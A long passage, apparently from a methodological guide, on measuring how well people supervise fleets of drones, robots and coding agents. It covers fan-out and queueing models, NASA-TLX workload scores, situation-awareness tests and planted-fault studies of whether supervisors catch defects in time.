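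The formula with waiting consistently gives the wrong answer, predicting that one person can manage fewer than two robots. This is probably because it counts time spent in queues twice. With eight robots, each robot's cycle lasted about 136 seconds and included 15.7 seconds of help, so the person was busy about 93% of the time. Most of the waiting must therefore have been in queues.

Crandall and Cummings tried two further methods in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007). The first, counting the robots active at once, gave a reasonable estimate, about four robots, only with the team of eight. The second, which also used how well robots performed with and without human attention, predicted three from most team sizes and five from the team of six. None of the four methods reliably found the right range.

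The experiment had only 12 participants, mostly students, and its robots always had their exact location, so the results can't be used to estimate how many real robots a professional could supervise. They are still a reason for evaluators not to test with one or two drones and extrapolate to a fleet.

### Identical, independent and evenly spaced

The basic formula assumes that all the systems are alike, that their problems are unrelated, and that switching between them takes no extra time, but none of these assumptions is quite true of the drones.

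Xu and colleagues estimated fan-out from trials with three pilots before their experiment with mixed-reality headsets. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. But half of the requests were take-offs that needed about five seconds, and the rest were GPS faults and route changes, which took 38 and 51 seconds. If two drones needed route changes in a row, a third would wait well over a minute. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound, because delays and poor camera pictures would lengthen interactions outside a simulator. They regard five to ten drones as the practical range. One licensed pilot said that five would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

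Problems also tend to happen at the same time. Noon glare can disrupt every drone over the solar farm at once, and drones launched together will run low on battery at about the same time. Staggered launches would help only with the batteries. Drones can also get in each other's way. When Olsen and Wood started all their robots in one corner of a maze, the area was too crowded for people to use many of them, so the measured fan-out was low even though the supervisors could have handled more robots.

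The effects of switching between robots are harder to measure. In the maze experiment, people took about 1.7 seconds to choose the next robot whatever the size of the team, and total interaction time fell slightly as the team grew. But with more robots, they less often chose the one that most needed help, according to a simulation of the best choices. A larger team can therefore make decisions worse without making them slower. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from cursor movements when someone had turned to a drone, but not when that person had understood its situation, so they could not separate the time spent switching from the rest of the interaction.

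Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the formula also leaves out false alarms. If each solar-farm drone raises one false alarm per cycle and the supervisor spends ten seconds checking it, each drone takes up 50 seconds of the supervisor's time per 280-second cycle, instead of 40. Fan-out falls from 7 to 5.6, even though the drones fly as well as before.

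Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out, and that their own version, which separates the robot's ability from the person's estimate of it, was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same advantage in a new task. Each formula's error depends on how the researchers measured its inputs, so these results are consistent with the low predictions in the maze experiment. For the same reason, evaluators can't correct an old estimate by always subtracting a robot or two.

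All these formulas assume that the supervisor deals with one system at a time. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the newer model to groups that take a single command. Grouping allows much larger teams, but the supervisor sees less of each robot and has less control over it. At the solar farm, sending six drones to the west field with one command would save time until one drone needed a different command.

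### What a queueing model adds

A queueing model replaces the perfect timetable with random requests. Suppose each drone flies for an average of 240 seconds before it needs help, and each interaction takes an average of 40 seconds, with both times varying randomly (exponentially, in the standard version of the model). The supervisor notices every request at once and answers them in order. In the long run, the model gives these results:

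| Drones | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 90 seconds | Drones inspecting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 13 s | 4% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 64% | 33 s | 13% | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 64 s | 28% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 138 s | 61% | 5.7 |

Drones wait longer for the supervisor as the fleet grows, so the evaluator can't measure the wait once and treat it as fixed. The 20-second wait that gave a fan-out of 5 would be about right for four drones, but five drones would wait 33 seconds on average. There is also no single fleet size at which supervision fails. Going from seven drones to ten raises the average number working at once by less than one and more than doubles the average wait.

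The farm's choice depends on how long a drone can safely wait. If a drone can go from a low-battery warning to a forced landing in 90 seconds, as in the earlier example, seven drones are too many, because more than a quarter of requests would wait longer than that. If a waiting drone only hovers and loses time, seven may be worthwhile. The farm could also keep seven drones and have the supervisor handle battery warnings first, which would make routine requests wait a little longer. How busy a supervisor should be is a separate limit that belongs with workload measurement.

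A simulation can include more detail, such as which robot people tend to choose next. Crandall and Cummings built one from their own data on how robots performed with and without attention, how people selected robots and how long selection took. They ran it 10,000 times for each prediction, and it predicted the number of objects collected and robots lost rather than a single fan-out. The predictions followed the actual trends but were slightly worse than the actual results. They were least accurate for team sizes far from the one the simulation was based on, especially when it used data from two robots to predict results for eight. A simulation doesn't remove the basic problem that people behave differently when they have more to do.

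Queueing models can also represent mixed fleets. For example, Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an MIT simulation in which one operator deploys aircraft, ships and underwater vehicles. The evaluator would need separate neglect and interaction times for each type of vehicle.

### Reading a staffing ratio

Companies often describe their staffing as a number of systems per worker. This ratio is easy to confuse with fan-out, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems need help at once. Reported figures for Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, differed widely. In November 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, counting its whole operations staff. Cruise then told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless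 cars, and that cars were in a remote-assistance session between 2% and 4% of the time.

These figures are compatible because most operations staff were not remote assistants. If each car needs help 2% of the time, an average of 0.3 cars in a group of 15 need help at any moment. With 20 cars at 4%, the average is 0.8. An assistant would therefore be busy for 30% to 80% of a shift, which is a very wide range for judging whether the job is manageable. Cruise also said that assistants answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds. One person responsible for 20 fixed cars could hardly do that at the upper end of the range, but a pool of assistants could, since any free member can take the next request. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, so the example is more useful for its arithmetic than as a guide to staffing in 2026.

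The same arithmetic applies to robots that learn tasks by practice. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would keep one operator busy for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. Dividing activity time by interaction time gives fan-outs of about 118 and 32 for the tasks at either end of that range. The estimate multiplies measurements from a single robot, since nobody ran ten together, and the paper warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long waits can be.

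*HELP* (2026) describes a system that people have run, in which two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots, resets them and decides which ones need a takeover. The other stays at a virtual-reality station and controls robots by hand when notified. Neither supervises six robots alone, so the ratio of six robots per person does not show that one person could run six.

For delivery robots, the number of robots per operator also means little without a description of the job, because two companies could each report ten robots per operator while asking their staff to do quite different work. *Attune* (2026) distinguishes remote operators who watch camera feeds continuously from those who respond to alerts. Operators who respond to alerts can use one robot's neglect time to help another, but those who must watch every crossing have no neglect time to use, even if they rarely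 intervene.

Coding agents present a further problem because much of the supervisor's work comes after the agent has finished, and rushing that work raises the fan-out. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its developer needs ten minutes to review the result and write the next instruction, the fan-out is 3. If the developer only skims the agent's summary and spends two minutes, the fan-out rises to 11, even though neither the agent nor the interface has improved. This could well happen, since experienced developers admit to taking shortcuts in their reviews. An evaluator who wants to know how many agents a developer can supervise should therefore plant some errors in the agents' work and count only the interaction times of developers who find them.

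## Measuring the supervisor's workload

A supervisor who has time for seven drones may still find seven too demanding, because fan-out accounts for how long each interaction takes but not how hard it is. Choosing a safe landing place in a gust requires more mental effort than confirming a route, even if both take 40 seconds. Evaluators usually measure this difference by asking the supervisor how demanding the work was.

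Most studies that measure the supervisor's workload use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

### Six ratings and two ways to combine them

After a task, the supervisor rates its mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (time pressure), then her own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Five run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor because, as Hart and Staveland explain in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, better performance usually goes with lower workload. This reversal is easy to overlook. A supervisor who means to report excellent performance but marks 90 instead of 10 raises her average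 workload score by about 13 points.

In the original version she also weights the six scales. She sees every possible pair, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight. If *r* is a rating and *w* its weight, the two scores are

$$\text{unweighted}=\frac{1}{6}\sum r_i\qquad\qquad\text{weighted}=\frac{1}{15}\sum w_i r_i$$

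Suppose the solar-farm supervisor gives these answers after a morning with five drones.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 970 |
| Score | 50 | | 65 |

Both scores describe the same morning, but the unweighted score is lower, mainly because it includes physical demand, which hardly matters to someone sitting at a desk. Leaving that scale out raises the average from 50 to 58. The other seven points of the difference arise because the scales she rated highest also have her largest weights.

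An evaluator who compared one console's weighted score with another's unweighted score could therefore find a 15-point difference where none exists. Readers often can't tell which score a paper reports. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) examined 75 CHI papers that measured workload. Fourteen reported using the unweighted version, two reported using the weighted one, and most of the rest didn't make it clear.

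### Whether the weights are worth two minutes

Hart and Staveland introduced the weights because people define workload differently. They found that weighted scores varied less from person to person than a single overall rating. Babaei and colleagues cite a later analysis by Nygren, who attributed the lower variation to averaging several ratings and not to the weights. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) reviewed 29 studies that compared weighted and unweighted scores. The unweighted score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so she suggested that researchers could use either.

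The paired comparisons also restrict what a supervisor can express. *Weight watchers* points out that she can't directly say two scales are equally important, and that consistent choices always give the top scale a weight of 5 out of 15, or 33%. A task that was as mentally demanding as possible and undemanding in every other way would get a weighted score of only 33 and an unweighted score of 17.

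*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) defends the weights on different grounds, arguing that they show where the workload comes from, which the ratings alone do not. At the solar farm, a large weight on temporal demand would suggest giving the supervisor fewer drones, and a large weight on mental demand would suggest more help with decisions. This only works if she weights the scales for the task she has just done, as the 1988 instructions require. In her 2006 review, Sandra Hart describes weights that people choose at the start of a study according to their personal definition of workload. The evaluator would learn something about the supervisor from those weights, but very little about the farm.

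Collecting the weights takes up to two minutes, on top of less than a minute for the ratings. The extra time is worthwhile if the evaluator wants a diagnosis. For comparing two consoles, the unweighted score is simpler and apparently about as good.

### How much a score of 50 says

Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, so 50 is slightly above average. But averages vary with the type of task, the technology and the setting. There is also no agreed "redline" above which workload is too high, and in 2006 Sandra Hart thought a generally useful one was still a long way off.

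A NASA-TLX score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in workload. The scale also lacks a true zero, since two groups who only waited had average scores of 12 and 15. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions the scale's level of measurement, which determines whether the ratings can be meaningfully added and averaged.

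The performance scale can also make the workload score misleading when people compensate for a poor system. Suppose our supervisor concentrates just as hard the next morning but gets a better result, and rates her performance 10 instead of 40. Her unweighted score falls from 50 to 45, although the work was no easier.

In the most worrying recent result, Babaei and colleagues found that two workload questionnaires didn't distinguish the easy version of a task from the hard one. Ninety-eight people typed with a single key while the computer highlighted groups of letters in turn, for one second each in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People needed 11.8 steps per letter in the hard version and 5.6 in the easy one, but on the first questionnaire the hard version's average workload score was 48 and the easy version's was 52, a difference that was not statistically significant.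 Scores on the two questionnaires were only weakly correlated (0.23).

This is weaker evidence against NASA-TLX than it looks. The steps in the hard version were half as long, so people took about six seconds per letter in both versions. They may have missed more letters in the hard version without finding it much more demanding. Each person also rated only one version, and Hart and Staveland had warned that people differ widely in the numbers they give but rank tasks fairly consistently. In their validation study, six men each did many tasks, and average scores for different versions of a supervisory task ranged from 47 to 73.

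When supervisors use the NASA-TLX questionnaire to compare two consoles, the same people should rate both, in varying order and on the same medium. Hart and Staveland found that people gave scores seven points higher on a computer than on paper. With those precautions, NASA-TLX is a reasonable way to find out which console feels harder to use, but a poor way to decide whether either is acceptable. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) reports that the questionnaire meets only 38% of the database's guidelines for developing a scale.

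### One question, asked often

A rating at the end of a session does not show when the work was hard. Suppose a drone supervisor's workload is 20 for 50 quiet minutes and 80 for 10 frantic ones. Her average is 30 and her peak is 80, and nobody knows how much each affects her rating. The designer needs to know this because staggering the drones' requests would lower the peak without changing the average.

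Asking a single question at intervals solves this problem. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how workload changes when drones join or leave a group. In two online studies with a total of 34 people, participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, the number of drones ranged from 4 to 20 and changed by two at a time. In the second, it ranged from 8 to 24 and changed by 4 to 16 at a time.

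After a small increase in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload the same as or lower than when they had already been watching that number. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher. Hunt and colleagues conclude that small increases ease people in and small decreases leave a "workload residue". The effect disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, which they attribute to a mental reset. They had predicted that larger changes would move the ratings further from normal. Accuracy was about the same after small increases and small decreases, but it fell after increases of eight or more and rose after decreases of that size.

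A simpler explanation for the ratings is that people who barely notice the change from eight drones to ten may just repeat their last number. Ten drones would then be rated easier than usual after eight, and eight would be rated harder than usual after ten. After a large jump, people would notice the difference and choose a new number. The results may not carry over to a morning at the solar farm, because the clips were very short and software could do the task of spotting a missing drone. Under either explanation, an evaluator who tests several fleet sizes should vary their order, because four drones could otherwise get a worse rating simply for coming after five.

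### Measures that do not depend on opinion

The supervisor's performance at her main job, the most obvious alternative measure, suffers only once she has more work than she can handle. If three drones take half her attention and four take two-thirds, she may do just as well with four as with three. Pina and colleagues review several methods that can detect such differences. Each has its own drawbacks, and each is also affected by something other than workload.

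| Measure | What it detects | Cost | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-question scale | Changes in how hard the work feels | A few seconds and an interruption each time | People use the numbers differently |
| Secondary task | Attention left over from the main task | It can disrupt the main task | The two tasks may need different abilities |
| Heart | Effort: the interval between beats usually varies less as workload rises | Sensors on the body and analysis of noisy data | Stress |
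| Eyes | Mental demand: pupils widen and blinks become rarer | An eye tracker, training and long analysis | Light and emotion |
| Brain | Shifts in workload from second to second, through electrodes on the scalp | Specialist equipment and analysis, usually in a laboratory | Changes in alertness |

A secondary task works best when it is a natural part of the job. At the solar farm, the electrician could send the supervisor short text questions during the morning. If she takes four seconds to answer when supervising three drones and 11 seconds when supervising five, the larger fleet leaves her less spare attention, which she would need in an emergency. If the electrician asked the questions aloud, she might answer promptly even when the screen was overwhelming her, because listening interferes less with watching a screen than reading does. Pina and colleagues advise against combining this method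 with self-ratings, presumably because people would include the extra task in their rating.

Body sensors can measure the supervisor's workload continuously without interrupting her. Software could use their readings to hold back routine messages until she had time to read them. But her heart would also react to the sight of a drone falling, even if the fall gave her no work to do. Pina and colleagues recommend these measures only for the laboratory.

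Different methods of measuring workload frequently give conflicting results. Matthews (2019) suggests that workload ratings may describe how people see themselves and be only loosely related to their brain activity. If so, a questionnaire showing high workload and a brain recording showing low workload can both be correct. Evaluators should decide which measure to rely on before the trial, because afterwards it will be tempting to report whichever one favours the new console.

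### Busy time and the 70% ceiling

Busy time, or "utilization", is the share of a session that the supervisor spends dealing with the systems. Software can log it without asking her anything. It can also be estimated in advance from neglect time (*NT*) and interaction time (*IT*). If each of five drones needs 40 seconds of attention in every 280-second cycle, then

$$\text{busy time}=\frac{N\times IT}{NT+IT}=\frac{5\times 40}{280}=71\%$$

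Busy time normally excludes monitoring, so the supervisor monitors the whole fleet in the 80 seconds left in each cycle. With seven drones, the fan-out given by the basic formula, she would have no time left for monitoring.

This calculation assumes that no drone ever waits. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) counts three kinds of waiting: in a queue, before the supervisor notices a problem, and while she works out what to do with the vehicle. Waiting reduces the share of time she is busy, because a drone hovering in a queue is not flying towards its next problem. In the earlier queueing model, five drones kept her busy 64% of the time instead of 71%, even though they were getting worse service.

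Many designers treat 70% as the largest share of the time a supervisor should be busy. Christin Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, cites three earlier works for the claim that performance drops significantly above that level. Her experiment could not test the claim because her participants were busy only 11% of the time. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, provide some support. In their experiment with 74 people, busier supervisors left vehicles waiting longer because they used their attention inefficiently, and a simulation that included this relation made more accurate predictions. This is a good reason to leave supervisors some spare time, but it does not show that performance starts to drop at 70%.

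Even if a supervisor never tired, queues alone would make performance worse as her busy time rose. In the queueing model, the average wait grows faster as she gets busier, with no sudden change at 70%. Some requests wait too long even at 64%, so staying below the 70% ceiling doesn't guarantee safety.

The ceiling is therefore best treated as a warning to look more closely. Busy time also doesn't measure difficulty, so an hour of confirming routes counts the same as an hour of emergency landings.

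### Too little to do

A supervisor can also have so little to do that she stops paying attention. Christin Hart studied this with 30 people who each supervised four simulated military vehicles for four hours. The software prompted them to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. The required work took an average of 1.9% of their time, but they were busy for 11.4% because they made plans and searches that nobody had requested. The three groups were about equally busy, although the 10-minute group had to review plans three times as often as the 30-minute group. Measured busy time can therefore depend as much on what people choose to do as on what the system requires.

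Even with this extra work, participants spent most of the session distracted, and their attention declined over the four hours. Those who paid more attention to the screen generally performed better, especially at tracking targets. Busier participants did better at finding and destroying targets, but their interventions seemed to hinder the software's tracking.

Boredom did not clearly harm overall performance. Participants did better in some respects and worse in others than those in an earlier study with a moderate workload. Hart gave them internet access, magazines and each other's company, partly as possible distractions. In a stricter control room, they might have been less distracted, or more of them might have stared blankly at the screen. The experiment shows that people's attention drifts when they have little to do, but not how much work would keep them attentive.

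A questionnaire may not reveal that a supervisor has too little to do, because boredom can be tiring. Sandra Hart noted in her 2006 review that watching for rare events can create an extremely high workload even when the task seems undemanding. A supervisor who is busy 5% of the time and scores 70 on NASA-TLX may be struggling to stay alert, and having fewer drones to supervise would probably make that harder.

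### When less work means less supervision

A low workload score is just as ambiguous. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers work on unfamiliar existing software. They compared GitHub Copilot Ask, an assistant that works alongside the developer, with Copilot Agent, which can do much more of the task alone. With the agent, the average time per task fell by 61.7% and the NASA-TLX score by 57.4%, but the code was not significantly more correct. Developers also moved from active collaboration to passive supervision, so Appelt and Glauben warn of over-reliance and the loss of skills.

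The drop in workload is harder to interpret than the time saved. If the score started at 50, for example, it would have fallen to about 21, not far above the scores of people who were only waiting. The agent may have taken over tedious work and left developers free to check the result, or developers may have stopped checking. Either would lower mental demand, effort and time pressure, and a developer who had missed a defect would probably rate her own performance as good. The result for correctness doesn't show which happened, because it depends on the agent's code as well as the developer's checks. A sample of 24 people could also be too small to reveal a modest change in correctness in either direction.

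Busy time falls whether the tool is good or the supervisor is inattentive, so the evaluator also needs to know how many of the system's failures the supervisor catches. Suppose two supervisors at the solar farm both score 25 with new software that sorts the alerts. The evaluator then makes the software leave ten obvious faults off its list. One supervisor finds nine of them in the thermal pictures and the other finds two. The software has made the first supervisor's job easier, but the second has largely stopped supervising it.

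Both should fill in the questionnaire before the planted faults are revealed. Babaei and colleagues point out that doing badly can make a task seem more demanding, so a supervisor who learns that she missed eight faults may rate the morning's work as harder than it felt at the time.

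## Testing whether supervisors notice failures in time

A supervisor can have attention to spare and still not know what her drones are doing. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles on a space station inspection task. Situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but 30% of participants showed no correlation between the two on either of the study's workload measures. Evaluators therefore test awareness separately from workload, either by asking the supervisor about the situation or by making something go wrong and seeing whether she deals with it.

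### Asking the supervisor what is going on

A supervisor can be good at perceiving what is happening but poor at understanding it or anticipating what will happen next, so the evaluator needs questions for each level of situation awareness.

| Level | Question for the drone supervisor | What she needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which drone has the lowest battery? | A recent look at the gauges |
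| Understanding | Which drones cannot finish their row and still get home? | Battery, distance and wind taken together |
| Anticipating | Which drone will need your help next? | An idea of how each flight will go over the next few minutes |

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the evaluator stops a simulation at random moments, blanks the displays, asks such questions and compares the answers with the simulator's record. The FleetScape researchers tested their drone pilots similarly. Suppose our supervisor correctly answers nine of ten questions on perception, six of ten on understanding and three of ten on anticipation. Her 60% average doesn't show that she reads the screen well but seldom anticipates the next problem. A forecast of when each drone must land would probably help her more than a larger battery gauge.

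Anticipating events can matter more than knowing the present situation. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tested air traffic control instructors on simulated traffic and counted the control actions they still had to perform. Instructors who were better at answering questions about the future had fewer actions left, while those who were better at questions about the present had more, perhaps because they focused on the present and neglected what came next.

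SAGAT requires the evaluator to be able to pause the task, and it relies on memory. A supervisor may sensibly leave a number on the display instead of memorising it, and then fail the question when the screen goes blank. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this reliance on memory by leaving the displays on while the supervisor works. The evaluator asks whether she is ready, asks the question once she says yes, and times her answer. If the question is which battery is lowest, she might answer in two seconds if she already knows, five if she knows where to look, and 15 if she has to hunt for the gauge.

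In *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques*, Pierce, Strybel and Vu (2008) found that the time people took to answer questions predicted their performance on a simple air traffic task better than the accuracy of their answers did, but that performance declined when they had to answer as they worked. To limit this interference at the solar farm, the electrician could ask the supervisor by radio which drone will leave the west field first, since such a question is a normal part of the job. But this is almost the same as the secondary task that measures spare attention, so a slow answer could mean either poor awareness or a heavy workload.

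The cheapest method is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. After the task, the supervisor rates ten items. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern her supply of attention, such as her concentration and spare capacity. The other three concern her understanding, including the quality of the information she had. The evaluator adds up the ratings in each group and calculates

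$$\text{SART}=\text{understanding}-(\text{demand}-\text{supply})$$

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. It reports that SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. Both figures come from analyses by Mica Endsley, who invented SAGAT. Self-ratings generally had little or no correlation with either test.

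### Why people misjudge their own awareness

A supervisor rating her own awareness cannot account for problems she doesn't know about. If a drone has strayed off course without her noticing, she may rate her awareness highly because the screen looks normal. A good result can also raise her rating afterwards, whatever she knew at the time. People also interpret the rating differently. Pina and colleagues cite an experiment by Vidulich and Hughes in which about half the participants judged their awareness by how much information they had attended to, and the other half by how much they thought they had missed.

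Self-ratings are still useful. The FleetScape pilots correctly reported that their awareness fell as the fleet grew. An evaluator also needs both a rating and a test to find out whether a supervisor is overconfident. Overconfidence matters because a supervisor who knows she has lost track will probably look again before acting.

The danger lies in using ratings alone, as Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, did. Their 18 participants monitored a simulated ground vehicle or drone that travelled by itself for about ten seconds. A sound then announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants followed events on screens, through a vest whose vibrations indicated where each hazard was coming from, or through both. With the vest alone, the screens were off. Each person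 did three trials in each of the six conditions and filled in SART and NASA-TLX after every trial. The average SART scores were:

| Vehicle | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, and reported no significant difference in workload between the displays. They reported lower awareness and a higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the ground vehicle. That difference may come from the test setup rather than from flight itself, because drone hazards could start from 14 positions at three heights, while ground hazards could start from only eight positions on one level. The vest also used a more complicated code for the drone.

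Wang and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that vibration alone is sufficient for hazard awareness. In the drone condition, switching from screens to the vest raised the average score by 5.5 points. Judging from the averages for each group of items, about 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of demand and only about 2 from higher ratings of understanding. A blank screen can raise a SART score by giving people less to cope with, even if they know no more than before. Participants also reported the number, position and order of the hazards, which would have been a good test of knowledge, but the paper doesn't give the accuracy of those reports. Because a sound announced every hazard, the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would have noticed one unprompted.

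### Planting a fault and timing the response

Even tested knowledge only partly predicts what a supervisor will do. Endsley's analysis found an average correlation of about 0.46 between awareness and performance, but it left out results that fell well short of statistical significance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, reanalysed 38 of the papers with all 241 reported effects and got 0.29. The squared correlations imply that awareness would account for about 8% of the variation in performance instead of 21%. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate association.

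A more direct test is to plant a fault that calls for a recognisable response. Pina and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study by Midkiff and Hansman in which pilots about to land overheard radio messages suggesting that another aircraft was still on their runway. The researchers treated failure to act as a sign that a pilot was unaware. Most pilots asked air traffic control to confirm, rather than ignoring the messages or immediately breaking off the landing. Evaluators therefore need to decide before the trial which responses count as evidence of awareness, including sensible ones that fall short of the textbook action.

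Noticing a fault does not help if the remedy comes too late. Suppose the evaluator makes one drone's battery drain unusually fast without triggering an alarm, which will force the drone down after 90 seconds. The drone needs 25 seconds to reach a landing pad from anywhere on its row. Three supervisors take the test.

| | Ana | Beth | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the battery | 30 s | 30 s | Never |
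| Sends the drone home | 55 s | 75 s | Never |
| Result | Lands at 80 s | Forced down at 90 s | Forced down at 90 s |

The detection rate is two out of three, but only one drone gets home. The margin of safety is

$$\text{margin}=\text{time until harm}-(\text{time to notice}+\text{time to act}+\text{time for the action to work})$$

Ana's margin is 90 − (30 + 25 + 25) = 10 seconds, and Beth's is 90 − (30 + 45 + 25) = −10 seconds. Beth noticed the battery as early as Ana, so a louder alarm would not help her much. She needs a quicker way to choose a landing pad. Carla does need the louder alarm.

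The log records when a supervisor acted but not when she noticed the failure. An eye tracker records only when she first looked at the gauge. The evaluator could ask her to say aloud when something seems wrong, but this might make her more watchful.

Average times can also mislead, because people who never notice have no time to include. If ten supervisors all notice a fault after 40 seconds with one display, but with another display five notice after 20 seconds and five never notice, the second display has the shorter average time. Reporting the share who rescued the drone before the deadline avoids this mistake. Pina and colleagues also advise against measuring ordinary workload or performance in the same session, since the planted emergencies make both unrepresentative.

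### Separating a good eye from a quick trigger

A supervisor could catch every planted fault by flagging every case, so the test has to include sound cases. Suppose the evaluator gives her 100 inspection reports, 20 of which contain a planted fault. She flags 12 of the 20 faulty reports and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. The same two measures describe the software's alerts.

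Signal detection theory uses these rates to separate how well she can tell faulty reports from sound ones from how readily she flags a report. It assumes that every report looks suspicious to her to some degree. Faulty reports look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags any report above a certain threshold. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

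$$\text{sensitivity}=z(H)-z(F)=0.25-(-1.28)\approx1.5$$

$$\text{bias}=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}=-\frac{0.25-1.28}{2}\approx0.5$$

A sensitivity of 1.5 means the average faulty report looks 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious to her than the average sound one. If she compared a faulty report with a sound one, she would pick the faulty one about 86% of the time. A sensitivity of zero would mean she was guessing.

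The bias measures how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between the two averages. Hers is positive, at 0.5, so she wants more evidence than the midpoint before she flags a report. Researchers call such a bias cautious, meaning cautious about raising an alarm, which is risky if a missed fault can start a fire. Her threshold would suit this set of reports if missing a fault were about twice as bad as a needless flag. If it were 20 times as bad, she should flag far more reports.

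A colleague might catch 16 of the 20 faults but also flag 20 of the 80 sound reports. His sensitivity is also about 1.5, and his bias is close to zero. He finds four more faults because he flags reports more readily, not because he recognises faults better. The first supervisor could match him if her manager told her that needless flags were acceptable. She would need better training or clearer evidence in the reports to raise her sensitivity.

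With only one test of 100 reports, her true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.2. The formulas also assume that her suspicion varies as much among faulty reports as among sound ones. Live monitoring is harder to score because a quiet hour has no definite number of "sound cases" unless the evaluator divides it into fixed intervals.

### When the agent's work looks fine

The most detailed recent planted-fault test is in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they had realised only afterwards that they had accepted work without checking it. The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it wrote code with a defect that an automatic check did not catch. In the other two,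 the check failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, but the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functions.

One silent defect made a program that totalled members' charges ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

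Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight, only one of which depends on the outcome.

| Kind of oversight | What it covers | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
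| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural | What they visibly did to check | Reading code, rereading requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
| Effective | Whether they found and fixed the defect | Fixed or not fixed |

Most people were active, as the record of their checks on the 71 tasks shows.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
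|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

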